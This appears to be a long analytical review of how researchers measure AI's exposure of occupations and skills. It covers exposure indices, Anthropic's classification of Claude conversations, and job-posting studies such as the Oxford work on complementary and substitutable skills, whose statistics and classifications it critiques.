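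### What exposure leaves out

Eloundou and colleagues' scores do not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. Telemarketers and literature professors are close together in the Felten ranking, but few people would expect the same future for both. The two effects are also hard to separate statistically. A 2022 study by David Autor and co-authors, which Eloundou and colleagues cite, found that occupations more exposed to automation also tend to be more exposed to augmentation.

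Exposure scores also leave out the scale effect, so they stay the same however much customer demand grows. Suppose that AI halves the time a translator needs for tasks that take up 80% of the working day. Each translation then needs 40% fewer hours, so translators lose work unless customers order at least 67% more.

The scores also disagree with each other. Eloundou and colleagues found that their measure was mostly unrelated to the 2018 version of the Felten scores after controlling for other measures, and they suggest that rating abilities gives a different picture of an occupation than rating tasks. All these measures describe what is technically possible, and Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise them for ignoring the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether and how fast firms adopt a technology.

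### The IMF's complementarity index

In 2023 Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried to separate helpful from harmful exposure. They kept the Felten scores and added an index of potential complementarity for each occupation. They assumed that society will be slower to leave a job to a machine if mistakes are serious, somebody must take responsibility, or the work depends on personal contact.

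The index uses eleven features that O\*NET records about the conditions of work, and one about preparation:

- communication (face-to-face discussion, public speaking)
- responsibility (for results, for other people's health)
- physical conditions (work outdoors, closeness to other people)
- criticality (consequences of an error, freedom to decide, frequency of decisions)
- routine (degree of automation, how structured the work is)
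- the amount of education and training the job requires

Pizzinelli and colleagues then reduced each occupation's exposure in proportion to how far its complementarity index was above the lowest index, so an occupation 0.3 above the minimum keeps 70% of its exposure. Judges and clerks may both work mainly with documents and score high on exposure, but judges' responsibility and freedom to decide put them in the high-complementarity group, while clerks are in the low-complementarity group. In 2024, IMF researchers applied the method to whole economies and classified about 60% of jobs in advanced economies as exposed, and roughly half of those as low in complementarity.

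The index is useful because it includes reasons for keeping a person in a job that do not depend on what machines can do. But its features were chosen by judgement, not derived from changes in pay or employment. A rule that requires a human signature protects the person who signs, but it does not guarantee that the person's skill gains value. If judges work faster and the number of cases does not rise, courts need fewer judges. The index also gives each occupation a single score, so a judge's drafting skill gets the same protection as the authority to decide.

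### Sorting conversations with Claude

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to classify about a million anonymised conversations that people had with it in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers did not see the individual texts. Claude matched each conversation to the closest O\*NET task and assigned it one of five patterns of interaction.

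Two of the patterns count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over the whole task, for example by asking Claude to format a document. In a feedback loop, the user mainly passes on results, such as the error message from a program that doesn't run. The other three patterns count as augmentation. In task iteration, the user and Claude revise something together. In learning, the user asks for an explanation, and in validation, the user asks Claude to check the user's work. Handa and colleagues classified 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation.

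These patterns describe how people behave in a chat window. Handa and colleagues point out that they can't see what users do with the replies. A user who asks for a complete draft may spend an hour rewriting it, which would make the conversation look more automated than the work was. Claude may also display a skill that the user didn't want. Active listening was the second most common skill in its replies, probably because Claude tends to rephrase requests and ask clarifying questions. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI is replacing social skills.

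The shares of augmentation and automation have moved back and forth. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that augmentation accounted for 56% of conversations in January 2025 and automation for 41%. By August 2025 automation led by about 49% to 47%, and in November augmentation led again, by 52% to 45%. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory of earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, gives the augmentation share for February 2026 as 53%.

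Those figures cover people who use Claude's chat product. Businesses that build Claude into their own software mostly automate, and Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding tasks were moving from the chat product to this more automated use. So although the share in the chat product is stable, the work as a whole may be changing. One company's customers are also a poor sample of the workforce. In the latest release, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 users, about 30% of whom worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic had published no newer data on its dashboard by mid-November.

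The June survey is a reason not to treat automation as a sign that a skill is losing value. Users who handed over more of their tasks to AI were more likely to report that it had raised the market value of their skills, and they were more optimistic about their future pay. They may have been enthusiasts to begin with, and they reported opinions, not wages. Still, the result fits the calculator example, in which automating one skill raised the value of another.

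Researchers can also classify exposure by the work that remains after automation. In the January report, Anthropic removed from each occupation the tasks it had seen Claude perform, then compared the education required before and after. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases and payment collection, so their remaining work would require less skill. Property managers' remaining work would require more, because they would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. This comparison resembles Autor and Thompson's distinction between inventory and accounting clerks, and it may be a better guide to future pay than the share of automated conversations. But it assumes that people stop doing every task for which others have used Claude.

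### From possible to observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined possible and actual use of AI in a measure they call observed exposure. Anthropic, where both work, published their paper, *Labor market impacts of AI*, in March. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed and Claude's records contain enough work-related use for it. The task gets full weight if that use is fully automated and half weight if it is augmentative. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

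Suppose workers in an occupation spend 50% of their time on tasks that Claude automates, 20% on tasks it helps with, 20% on tasks it could do but that don't appear in the usage records, and 10% on tasks it can't do. Observed exposure counts automated tasks in full and assisted tasks at half weight, so it is 50% + 10%, or 60%. The older measure, which ignores actual use, could be as high as 90%.

Observed exposure is often much lower than theoretical exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute such gaps to the models' limits, legal constraints, and the need for special software and human checks. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated approving prescription refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never observed Claude doing it. About 30% of workers,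 including cooks and lifeguards, had an observed exposure of zero.

The half weight for augmentation is a debatable assumption. It treats augmentation as a milder form of replacement, although augmentation can also raise demand for a skill. The measure's first condition also comes from ratings made in 2023, when the raters imagined a model that could read only 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing of recent events. A task that those raters thought impossible still counts as zero, even if Claude can now do it. Such tasks made up only 3% of Claude's use, so the error is probably small for now.

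Massenkoff and McCrory compared their scores with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 percentage points of additional observed exposure, while the 2023 scores alone showed no such relation. This is modest support because the projections are forecasts, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that earlier government forecasts did little better than extending past trends. They also found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

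Exposure scores from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest or used as inputs to newer measures. Some researchers have replaced human judgement with test results. Cantarella and colleagues collected 383 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, and matched them to O\*NET's abilities, skills and areas of knowledge by the similarity of their descriptions. A capability's exposure rises as models improve on the tests matched to it.

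They found that within an occupation, the capabilities more exposed to AI tended to require higher proficiency over time, which suggests that exposed skills don't simply become obsolete. But exposed occupations also required a narrower range of capabilities. For example, a worker might need to write better than before but need fewer other skills. Because O\*NET's ratings leave out pay, the study can't show whether employers value the remaining skills more.

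### Computer programmers under each method

The predictions can diverge widely for programmers. Their work is well documented in Claude's records, but it was a clear example of non-routine work in 2003, when a program that could write other programs on request seemed far off.

| Method | Result for programmers | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Routine-task rule (2003) | Non-routine cognitive work | Computers make them more valuable |
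| Frey and Osborne (2013) | 48% probability of automation | Uncertain |
| Task exposure (2023) | 94% for computer and mathematical occupations as a group | A large effect in an unknown direction |
| Observed exposure (2026) | 75%, the highest of any occupation | High risk of displacement |

The 2023 figure covers the whole occupational group that includes programmers. But observed exposure includes only tasks that the 2023 raters considered possible, so programmers must spend at least 75% of their time on such tasks. Under the IMF's criteria, programmers' long preparation and freedom to make decisions count towards complementarity, while their indoor work and limited contact with the public count against it.

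Anthropic's classification of conversations further divides the occupation between automation and augmentation. Handa and colleagues found that almost all feedback loops, which count as automation, involved coding and debugging, while work on the visible parts of websites often took the form of task iteration, which counts as augmentation. In June 2026 Anthropic also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, than in the company's other products. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when doing the same kind of task. The same programming skill can therefore count as augmented in a chat window and automated in Claude Code.

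None of the four methods measures how much more software customers would order if it became cheaper, so observed exposure of 75% doesn't mean employers will need 75% fewer programmers.

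## How are skills sorted into the two groups in job-posting data?

Exposure scores predict how a machine might affect a skill. To see whether employers behave as predicted, researchers use job postings. They group Lightcast's skill labels into clusters, then classify each cluster as complementary or substitutable. Both steps require judgement, and different choices can produce different results from the same postings.

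### Four ways to label a skill

The simplest method is a keyword dictionary, a list of words that indicate each kind of skill, which a program searches for in the advertisements. David Deming and Lisa Kahn built an influential one for *Skill Requirements across Firms and Labor Markets* (2018), a study of American advertisements for professional jobs. They count an advertisement as requiring cognitive skills if it contains a term such as "problem solving", "research", "critical thinking" or "statistics", and social skills if it contains a term such as "communication", "teamwork" or "negotiation". Eight more categories cover character, writing, customer service, project management, people management, finance, general computer skills and specific software.

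Deming and Kahn found that the skills employers requested varied a great deal even within narrowly defined occupations. Labour markets and firms with more requests for cognitive and social skills tended to pay more, especially where employers asked for both, which suggests that the two complement each other. Their dictionary groups similar skills together but doesn't classify them by whether machines will replace them, so researchers who use it have to make that judgement themselves.

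Anyone can rerun and check a dictionary search, but it matches only the listed words, whatever their meaning in context. For example, it would count "Research our company before you apply" as a request for research skills. Lightcast's language models reduce this problem by matching different wordings to one label.

Researchers can also take their labels from earlier studies of what machines do well. For example, they put translation in the substitutable group if several studies conclude that software can translate. This fixes the labels before anyone looks at the advertisements, which is an advantage, but the earlier studies may describe older machines or be forecasts that nobody has tested.

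A language model can assign the labels instead. In a study of freelance work, Ole Teutloff and co-authors had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether AI would replace, complement or not affect each group of jobs. This makes it practical to label thousands of skills, but the labels may change with the wording of the question or the version of the model. A model trained on public text has also learned from much of the debate about which jobs AI will replace, so agreement between its labels and the literature is only weak evidence that either is right.

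The last procedure labels skills by changes in demand for them. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, used more than 53 million American postings from 2010 to 2024 to find "new skills", which employers rarely requested in 2010–11 but often requested later. These skills were mostly in computing and analysis. Magrini (2026), in *Emerging skills in AI jobs*, an analysis for Lightcast, looks for skills rising in rank within AI-related jobs. Neither study sorts skills into complements and substitutes, but a researcher could do so by calling rising skills complementary and falling ones substitutable.

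Such labels can't be used to test whether demand for complementary skills rises, because the researcher chose those skills for their rising demand. Koll and colleagues avoid the problem by using demand to choose the skills and pay to evaluate them. They compare postings within the same detailed occupation, industry, firm, county and year, and control for the number of skills listed. Postings with at least one new skill offered 2–4% higher pay. A researcher who wants to study demand itself could infer the labels from one period, say 2018 to 2020, and test them on a later one.

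### How the Oxford study chose its labels

Mäkelä and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute take their labels for the two groups of skills from earlier research. The February 2025 version of their study (two authors) and the latest version, from June 2026 (five authors), use similar methods but differ in their data, skill lists and some results.

The researchers identified seven complementary clusters and a set of substitutable ones from a literature review. To match these to Lightcast's labels, they used a text-similarity measure to find the ten labels closest to each skill, then selected by hand the ones that fitted. Hand selection is necessary because similarly worded labels can refer to different skills. "Critical Care", for example, resembles "Critical Thinking" but is a branch of nursing.

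The table shows the clusters that the February 2025 version used in its main analysis, with some of the labels in each.

| Cluster | Group | Some of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical thinking | Complementary | Critical Thinking, Problem Solving, Logical Reasoning |
| Digital literacy | Complementary | Computer Literacy, Personal Computers, Computer Keyboards |
| Resilience and agility | Complementary | Adaptability, Stress Management, Willingness To Learn |
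| Technical proficiency | Complementary | Information Technology, Technical Curiosity |
| Ethics | Complementary | Business Ethics, Ethical Standards And Conduct |
| Working with others | Complementary | Communication, Management, Teamwork |
| Self-efficiency | Complementary | Self-Motivation, Strong Work Ethic |
| Basic data skills | Substitutable | Record Keeping, Filing |
| Summary and reporting | Substitutable | Memos, Report Writing |
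| Language and text review | Substitutable | Multilingualism, Editing, Writing |
| Customer service | Substitutable | Customer Service |
| Office and financial administration | Substitutable | Spreadsheets, Budgeting |

The complementary group has 71 labels and the substitutable group has 18. The complementary group includes Communication and Management, which employers request in almost every kind of job.

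Some entries are surprising. Critical Thinking is complementary, although economists dispute its classification. Multilingualism and Written English are substitutable, presumably because software translates and corrects text. But software replaces only part of either skill. A hospital hiring a bilingual nurse needs someone who can talk to frightened patients, and an employer who asks for good written English often wants someone who knows what to tell the reader. Familiarity with a computer keyboard is on the complementary list, although typing is among the first office skills that speech recognition could replace.

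The grouping also depends on small differences in wording. Writing is classed as substitutable and Communication as complementary, so a request for "good written communication" could count as either, depending on how Lightcast's software labels it. Deming and Kahn class both research and critical thinking as cognitive skills. The Oxford researchers put Research in an information management cluster, which they first listed as substitutable and then left out of the main analysis.

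### One advertisement under the rule

The February 2025 version counts a posting as an AI role if it lists at least one of 115 AI skills, such as TensorFlow, ChatGPT and chatbots. The researchers checked unclear cases by looking at which occupations' postings listed the skill. For example, they classified ChatGPT as a skill for using AI because it appeared mostly in advertisements for writers and editors. One skill is also enough to classify a posting as complementary or substitutable.

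Suppose a museum advertises for a membership officer to answer members' questions, edit the newsletter with ChatGPT, manage a small budget and work well in a team. Lightcast's software might extract five labels from the advertisement.

| Label extracted | How the rule codes the posting |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI role |
| Customer Service | Substitutable |
| Editing | Substitutable |
| Budgeting | Substitutable |
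| Teamwork | Complementary |

The museum's posting counts as an AI role because it lists ChatGPT. Its other four skills are Editing, Customer Service and Budgeting, which are substitutable, and Teamwork, which is complementary. The analysis counts the posting once in each group, even though three of the four skills are substitutable. Removing Editing would change nothing, because the other two substitutable skills would remain. If the museum removed Teamwork, which many employers list out of habit, the posting would no longer count as complementary. Without ChatGPT, it would be classified as a non-AI role, even if the officer used the program every day.

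Such thresholds are common. Magrini defines AI-related jobs in the same way but uses a list of more than 400 AI skills, so the same posting could count as an AI job in one analysis but not in the other. The OECD working paper *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market* likewise reports the share of vacancies that require at least one emotional, cognitive or digital skill.

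Mäkelä and colleagues set the threshold at one skill because requiring two or more would have excluded a large proportion of postings and nearly eliminated small clusters such as ethics. With this threshold, long advertisements qualify more easily than short ones. In the February 2025 version, an average of 14.2% of the skills in a non-AI posting were labelled complementary. If each listed skill independently had that chance of being complementary, 53% of postings with five skills would qualify, 78% of those with ten, and 95% of those with twenty.

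An employer who writes longer advertisements may appear to want more complementary skills without giving them any more weight. This matters for AI roles if their postings list more skills than others do. In the later version, the result for complementary skills turns negative once the researchers control for the number of skills listed, so AI roles are less likely to ask for a complementary skill than other postings that list as many skills.

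Whether to control for posting length depends on what the researcher wants to know. If AI leads employers to want more skills of every kind, comparing postings of equal length removes part of AI's effect. Without the control, the result may reflect only differences in posting length. The choice between counts and shares is similar.

The February 2025 version already controlled for the number of skills, and its result was still positive. It also reported the share of a posting's skills that are complementary, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. This share was 17.8% in AI roles and 14.2% in others, but a separate estimate put the increase associated with AI roles at only 0.91 percentage points, presumably after allowing for other differences between the jobs. The claim that AI roles emphasise complementary skills is therefore fragile, and any emphasis is probably modest.

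### The results of February 2025

The February 2025 version covers about 11.7 million American postings from 2018 to 2023, of which 47,871, or about one in 245, were for AI roles. The researchers first compared the shares of AI and non-AI postings that asked for each group of skills. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how a characteristic changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. They controlled for education, experience, full-time work, the number of skills listed, the year, whether the state had a large economy, and whether the occupation was knowledge work.

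AI roles had 22% higher odds of asking for a complementary skill and 35% lower odds of asking for a substitutable one. The paper describes these figures as differences in likelihood, which makes the first sound larger than it is. Close to 70% of non-AI postings already asked for a complementary skill, so their odds were 70 to 30, or about 2.33. Raising those odds by 22% gives about 2.84, or a probability of 74%. That is a difference of four percentage points, whereas a reader who took the 22% as a change in probability would expect a rise to 85%.

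The same conversion makes the substitutable result look larger. If 40% of comparable non-AI postings asked for a substitutable skill, odds 35% lower would mean that about 30% of AI postings asked for one.

Results also differed between clusters. Employers asked for analytical thinking, technical proficiency and resilience more often in AI roles, but generally asked for ethics and digital literacy less often. The researchers suggest that employers may take digital literacy for granted in these jobs. Among substitutable skills, requests for basic data skills were 86% lower in jobs that use AI applications and tools than in non-AI jobs. Requests for summary and reporting were 78% lower in jobs that involve language technology, where employers might expect a program to write the summary.

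These differences may come from the occupation more than from AI. The control for knowledge work is binary and groups sales staff, nurses, managers and software engineers together. Most AI roles are in computing. Machine-learning engineers rarely deal with customers, so their employers were unlikely to ask for customer service even before they used AI. To show that AI replaced the skill, a researcher would need to compare similar jobs with and without AI, or the same jobs before and after its adoption.

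As the researchers expected, AI roles that asked for substitutable skills offered 8% lower salaries. Unexpectedly, AI roles that asked for complementary skills also offered 4% less than AI roles that did not, after the controls. One possible explanation is that advertisements for highly paid specialists list tools and techniques, while those for junior staff list general qualities such as teamwork. Mäkelä and colleagues mention broader economic forces and differences between employers as possible causes, but test neither.

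The abstract of that version describes a significant wage premium for complementary skills, but the conclusion reports no evidence of one. The abstract's example is data scientists, and the separate analysis of that occupation did find higher pay: 4% more for resilience and agility, and 8% more for ethics. But a result for two clusters in one occupation can't support a general claim about seven clusters in all AI roles. Advertisements for data scientists also had 44% lower odds of mentioning ethics, the cluster with the highest premium, so demand and pay gave opposite classifications, as they did for the accounting clerks.

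### Effects on jobs that don't involve AI

The researchers also asked whether growth in AI roles changes the skills that employers want in other jobs. A company that hires AI specialists might, for example, need marketing staff who understand what the systems can do. The researchers grouped the postings by industry, occupation and region, then related the number of AI roles in each year to the number of non-AI postings in each skill group. They controlled for the total number of postings and for the number in the other skill group.

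Across industries, 1% more AI roles went with 0.054% more non-AI postings that asked for complementary skills. Mäkelä and colleagues conclude that a doubling of AI roles goes with a 5.4% rise, but an elasticity of 0.054 implies a rise of about 3.8%, because 2 to the power of 0.054 is about 1.038. Substitutable postings fell by an estimated 0.019%, but this was not statistically significant, so it could easily have arisen by chance. The comparison across occupations also found a significant rise for complementary skills and an insignificant fall for substitutable ones. Only the comparison across regions found both a significant rise for complementary skills and a significant fall for substitutable ones.

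The evidence for complements outside AI roles was better than the evidence for substitutes. This may be partly because a posting counts as complementary if it has just one of 71 labels.

The researchers then applied these estimates to official American vacancy figures. They calculated that each year AI was linked to 243,477 additional complementary vacancies outside AI, 145,637 fewer substitutable ones and 189,753 new AI postings, for a net gain of 287,593 jobs. The sum treats complementary and substitutable postings as separate jobs, but under the one-skill rule many postings belong to both groups, including the museum's. If the museum deleted Customer Service, Editing and Budgeting from its advertisement, there would be one fewer substitutable posting but the same number of jobs. The estimate also includes substitutable losses that were not statistically significant, so it is too uncertain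 to use as a count of jobs.

### What changed in the later version

The June 2026 version of the study by Mäkelä and colleagues uses nearly 30 million postings, covers another year and adds a comparison of companies. The table compares the main points.

| | February 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Postings | About 12 million in the main American analysis | Nearly 30 million from several countries |
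| Years | 2018–2023 | 2018–2024 |
| Levels of comparison beyond AI roles | Occupations, industries, regions | Companies, industries, regions |
| Clusters left out of the substitutable list | Information management; prediction and decision-making | Information management; forecasting; basic data skills |
| Pay for complementary skills | 4% lower in AI roles | 5% higher for resilience only |
| Demand for substitutable skills in AI roles | 35% lower odds in the US | Lower in the US, but not in the UK or in Australia and New Zealand |

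In the later version, the researchers could detect a premium for only one of the seven skill clusters, resilience. Their abstract describes meaningful premiums for complementary skills in general, particularly for managers and for sales and finance staff who work with AI. A reader of the abstract alone could reasonably conclude that most of these skills pay better, but the results for the separate clusters do not support this.

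The change in the result for substitutable skills is more serious. In the later version, employers ask for these skills less often in AI roles than in other jobs in the United States, but not in the UK or in Australia and New Zealand. Outside AI roles, according to the abstract, demand for these skills falls as AI spreads in the United States, the UK and Australia, which broadly agrees with the earlier version's check on British and Australian postings. A language model can translate or summarise as well in London as in New York, so if working with AI made these skills less necessary, one would expect some effect in AI roles in all these countries. Adoption may have been slower in some of them, or the American result may reflect which jobs American employers classify and advertise as AI roles.

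A check in the later version found that customer service also accounts for much of the American result. The cluster consists of a single label in the February 2025 list. Demand for it depends heavily on occupation, since call centres and shops request it constantly and software teams rarely do, so it isn't a good basis for a general conclusion about substitutable skills. Editing and bookkeeping would be more informative, because people in many occupations do some of both. The result may still be right about customer service, where chatbots have an obvious use, but it gives much less support for the claim that AI lowers demand for the whole group.

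### Is the classification circular?

A classification is circular if researchers sort skills using the result they want to test. Suppose a researcher calls teamwork complementary because AI employers request it, then reports that AI employers request complementary skills. That finding would hold even if AI had no effect on the value of teamwork.

Mäkelä and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this mistake by taking their clusters from the literature, but some of that literature already described what employers wanted. For six of the seven complementary clusters, the February 2025 version cites the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023*, which is based largely on a survey of employers about the skills they expect to need. Employers who expect to need more analytical thinking will probably ask for it in their advertisements, whatever their reason. Finding it there confirms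 that employers ask for the skills they said they would need, but it is weaker evidence about AI.

The definition causes a similar problem. The February 2025 version counts a skill as complementary if it helps people create or use AI systems, or if AI tools make it more effective. Technical proficiency, with labels such as Information Technology, meets the definition because people need it to build AI, so advertisements for AI-building jobs naturally mention it. Requests for it were 84% to 247% higher in three kinds of AI-building jobs than in non-AI jobs, but this is weak evidence of whether better AI raises the value of technical proficiency elsewhere.

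The strongest evidence of circularity is in the skills the researchers excluded. The later version leaves basic data skills, information management and forecasting out of the substitutable list because the researchers expected them to occur together with AI requirements. This is sensible because the February 2025 list of AI skills includes Predictive Modeling and Predictive Analytics, and an employer who wants either will often mention forecasting too. They would appear together because they describe nearly the same work, so the overlap would not be evidence of whether AI replaces forecasters.

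But the exclusion also removes skills that were likely to contradict the hypothesis that AI roles ask for fewer substitutable skills. The main analysis in the February 2025 version left out information management and the cluster for prediction and decision-making, although its appendix still listed both as substitutable. When the researchers examined these skills separately, they found that employers requested them more often in all eight types of AI role than in other jobs.

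An invented example shows how much excluding skills can matter. Suppose 30 of 100 AI postings and 40 of 100 other postings ask for a skill on the shorter substitutable list, so AI roles appear to need such skills less. Suppose another 15 of the AI postings, but only 3 of the others, ask for forecasting or information management but nothing on the shorter list. Including these two skills raises the totals to 45 and 43, and AI roles then appear to need substitutable skills slightly more. The effect on the Oxford estimates could be smaller or larger, and comparing the results with and without the excluded clusters would show which.

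Removing basic data skills complicates the charge that the exclusions favoured the hypothesis. In February 2025 this cluster was on the substitutable list and appeared much less often in postings for AI roles, as the hypothesis predicts, so removing it probably made the later result weaker. The researchers seem to have followed a rule about overlap with AI work rather than dropping whatever was inconvenient.

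The researchers applied the rule to only one group. They excluded forecasting because they expected it to overlap with AI work, but kept technical proficiency and analytical thinking, which also overlap, on the complementary list. A consistent test would either keep all the overlapping skills or remove them from both groups. Removing them would leave clusters such as resilience, teamwork and ethics, whose presence in an AI advertisement is harder to explain by the technical work itself.

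Evidence from Europe suggests that the excluded skills may have been in the wrong group. For *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), LISER, a social research institute in Luxembourg, examined more than 75 million vacancies from Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg between 2018 and 2023. It found that demand grew fastest for AI, data and prediction skills, and that employers increasingly asked for judgement, decision-making and leadership alongside them. Judged by demand, data and prediction skills look complementary, the opposite of what the Oxford researchers expected from the literature.

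The OECD paper raises the same doubt about office and financial administration, which the Oxford study treats as substitutable. It found that the skills most in demand in occupations highly exposed to AI were in management and business, including finance, administration and clerical tasks. An occupation can be exposed to AI without requiring AI skills, so the OECD paper and the Oxford study measure different jobs. Exposed occupations such as accounting also relied on administrative skills long before they used AI. Even so, readers of the Oxford study might not expect administration to be so prominent in the jobs that AI can affect most.

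### What the researchers say about cause

Mäkelä and colleagues state in the February 2025 version of their paper that their findings are associations and do not establish causality. They call for experiments, or studies that follow the same units over time, to find the causes. The paper's title, *How AI increases the demand for human skills*, makes a causal claim despite this caveat.

Several explanations other than AI's effect on skills are plausible. Companies that hire AI specialists may be growing faster, writing longer advertisements, or looking for adaptability in all their employees. An industry may also start to use more AI because it already has many analytical staff, in which case the skills led to the technology. Controlling for the total number of postings removes some of the influence of growth but doesn't show whether the skills or the AI came first.

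AI roles are also rare, which limits the precision of the estimates more than it affects claims about cause. To check their estimates, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 10,000 postings, each with about 41 AI roles on average. The average estimate for complementary skills was close to the original, but individual estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so detecting such a small difference required the full set of postings. A large sample reduces random error but does not remove the differences between AI employers and other employers.

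The OECD results depended on the comparison used. In occupations highly exposed to AI, the share of vacancies asking for at least one emotional, cognitive or digital skill rose by 8 percentage points. But when the analysis followed a panel of establishments, using differences in their AI exposure that were plausibly unrelated to their other circumstances, demand for these skills was beginning to fall.

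## Do employers ask less for substitutable skills and more for complementary ones?

The Oxford researchers compared AI roles with other jobs over the same years. Most other researchers compare job postings before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They generally find that employers now advertise less for work AI can take over. They agree much less on whether employers advertise more for work AI helps people do. Those who don't separate the two kinds of work often find no clear change.

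Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. The researcher measures how demand changed for a group that ChatGPT should affect, then subtracts the change for a group that it should not affect. If postings for writers fell by 10% while postings for plumbers rose by 5%, the estimated effect is a drop of 15 percentage points. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups changed at the same rate before the release.

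### Freelance work

Freelance platforms show changes in demand early, because clients buy small pieces of work and can stop as soon as they find something cheaper. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, studied more than 3 million postings from one large platform between January 2021 and September 2023. Clients tag each job with the skills it needs, usually three to eight. The researchers used a language model to group jobs with similar tags, then merged the smaller groups to get 116 skill clusters, such as blog writing and machine learning.

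They called a cluster substitutable if a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as an expert. They called it complementary if the work still needed an expert but the model could cut the expert's time by at least half, and unaffected if the model saved less time than that. This is the looser sense of "complementary", which does not imply that demand rises.

Two of the researchers first labelled the clusters by hand and settled on 55 labels they were confident about. They refined their instructions to GPT-4o until it agreed with 93% of these, had it label the rest, and corrected the answers they found unconvincing. This gave 12 substitutable clusters, 59 complementary ones and 45 unaffected ones. They judged the clusters by what ChatGPT could do in November 2022, which is why graphic design counts as unaffected. But they did the labelling in 2024, after other researchers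 had reported falling demand for freelance writers, which may have influenced them.

After the release, postings in the unaffected clusters rose by 17%, and postings in the substitutable clusters fell by 24% relative to the unaffected ones. Teutloff and colleagues subtract one figure from the other and conclude that substitutable postings fell by 7% in absolute terms. Because the 24% fall is relative, the two changes should be multiplied (1.17 × 0.76), which gives an absolute fall of about 11%.

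Demand fell most for writing and translation. Relative to the expected trend, it fell by 59% for "about us" pages, 52% for writing about real estate, 23% for translation between Western European languages and 20% for blog content. It fell less for translation of Arabic and Hebrew, which language models handled less well. Demand for editing did not fall significantly, although the Oxford researchers list editing as substitutable. The losses were concentrated in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less.

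Postings in complementary clusters grew by about 12%, slightly less than in the unaffected clusters, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The estimates are consistent with a relative gain of about 5% at most. If AI had made complementary skills much more valuable to clients, postings for them should have grown faster than postings for work that AI barely affected.

The average combines very different results. Demand for people who build AI chatbots nearly tripled and demand for machine learning rose by 24%, while postings fell in some other programming clusters. The two large gains are for building AI itself, so they are weak evidence of whether AI raises the value of other skills. Postings for novices grew by about 14% in complementary clusters but by about a third in unaffected ones, a relative fall of about 15%. Postings for more experienced freelancers roughly kept pace with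 those in unaffected clusters.

Teutloff and colleagues think it unlikely that postings fell because freelancers had changed, for example because weaker applicants had put clients off. Applicants per substitutable job rose by about 22%, which they attribute almost entirely to the fall in postings. They found no statistically significant change in the budgets that clients offered, but their estimate was a fall of about 12% that narrowly missed significance, so pay may have fallen too.

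Two checks support the main result. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random many times, they rarely got a gap as large as the real one. When they reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in May 2022, the gap disappeared. Neither check tests whether ChatGPT increased demand for the unaffected work. A client who saves money on copywriting may commission more illustrations, in which case the 24% overstates the loss.

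Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in occupations more exposed to generative AI had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after 2022. These effects are much smaller than 24%, probably in part because exposed occupations include people whom AI helps as well as people whom it replaces.

### Occupations in ordinary job advertisements

An employer who hires an office administrator pays for a bundle of tasks and can't stop paying for one of them when software takes it over. AI would therefore probably affect ordinary jobs more slowly than freelance work.

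In the World Bank working paper *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, Liu, Wang and Yu (2025) used 285 million American job postings that Lightcast collected from the start of 2018 to mid-2025. They compared occupations with similar exposure to generative AI but different vulnerability to substitution, a contrast like the one between judges and clerks in the IMF's complementarity index.

Postings for the more vulnerable half of occupations fell by 12% on average relative to the less vulnerable half. The gap grew from 6% in the first year after ChatGPT's release to 18% by the third. It was about 40% in administrative support and 30% in professional services, and also larger than average for jobs that required neither an advanced degree nor long experience.

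These figures are relative. If both halves started with 100 postings, a gap of 12% could mean that the vulnerable occupations fell to 88 while the others stayed at 100, or that the vulnerable occupations grew to 110 while the others grew to 125. The widening gap is consistent with firms gradually adopting a technology, but a long decline in clerical work could produce a similar pattern if it happened to speed up after 2022.

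Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025), in *Displacement or Complementarity?*, look for gains as well as losses. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Enhance or Eliminate?* (2026), a reprinted article about their research, describes their method and later results. The researchers had ChatGPT rate how far generative AI could automate more than 19,000 tasks from over 900 occupations. An occupation is prone to automation if it consists largely of structured, repetitive tasks that AI could do, and prone to augmentation if it mixes tasks AI can do with tasks that still need a person.

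In a dataset covering nearly all American vacancies from 2019 to March 2025, postings for automation-prone occupations fell by 13% after ChatGPT's release, with the largest reductions in finance and technology, and postings for augmentation-prone occupations rose by 20%. Postings for automation-prone occupations also listed 7% fewer skills.

The 20% rise is the best evidence in these studies that demand grows for work done alongside AI, and it is much more favourable than the freelance result. The definitions may explain part of the difference. Teutloff and colleagues call a cluster complementary if AI halves the time an expert needs, so clients need the expert for fewer hours unless they order more work. In the occupations that Zakerinia and colleagues call augmentation-prone, AI cannot do a substantial share of the tasks, so doing the other tasks faster can create more work for people.

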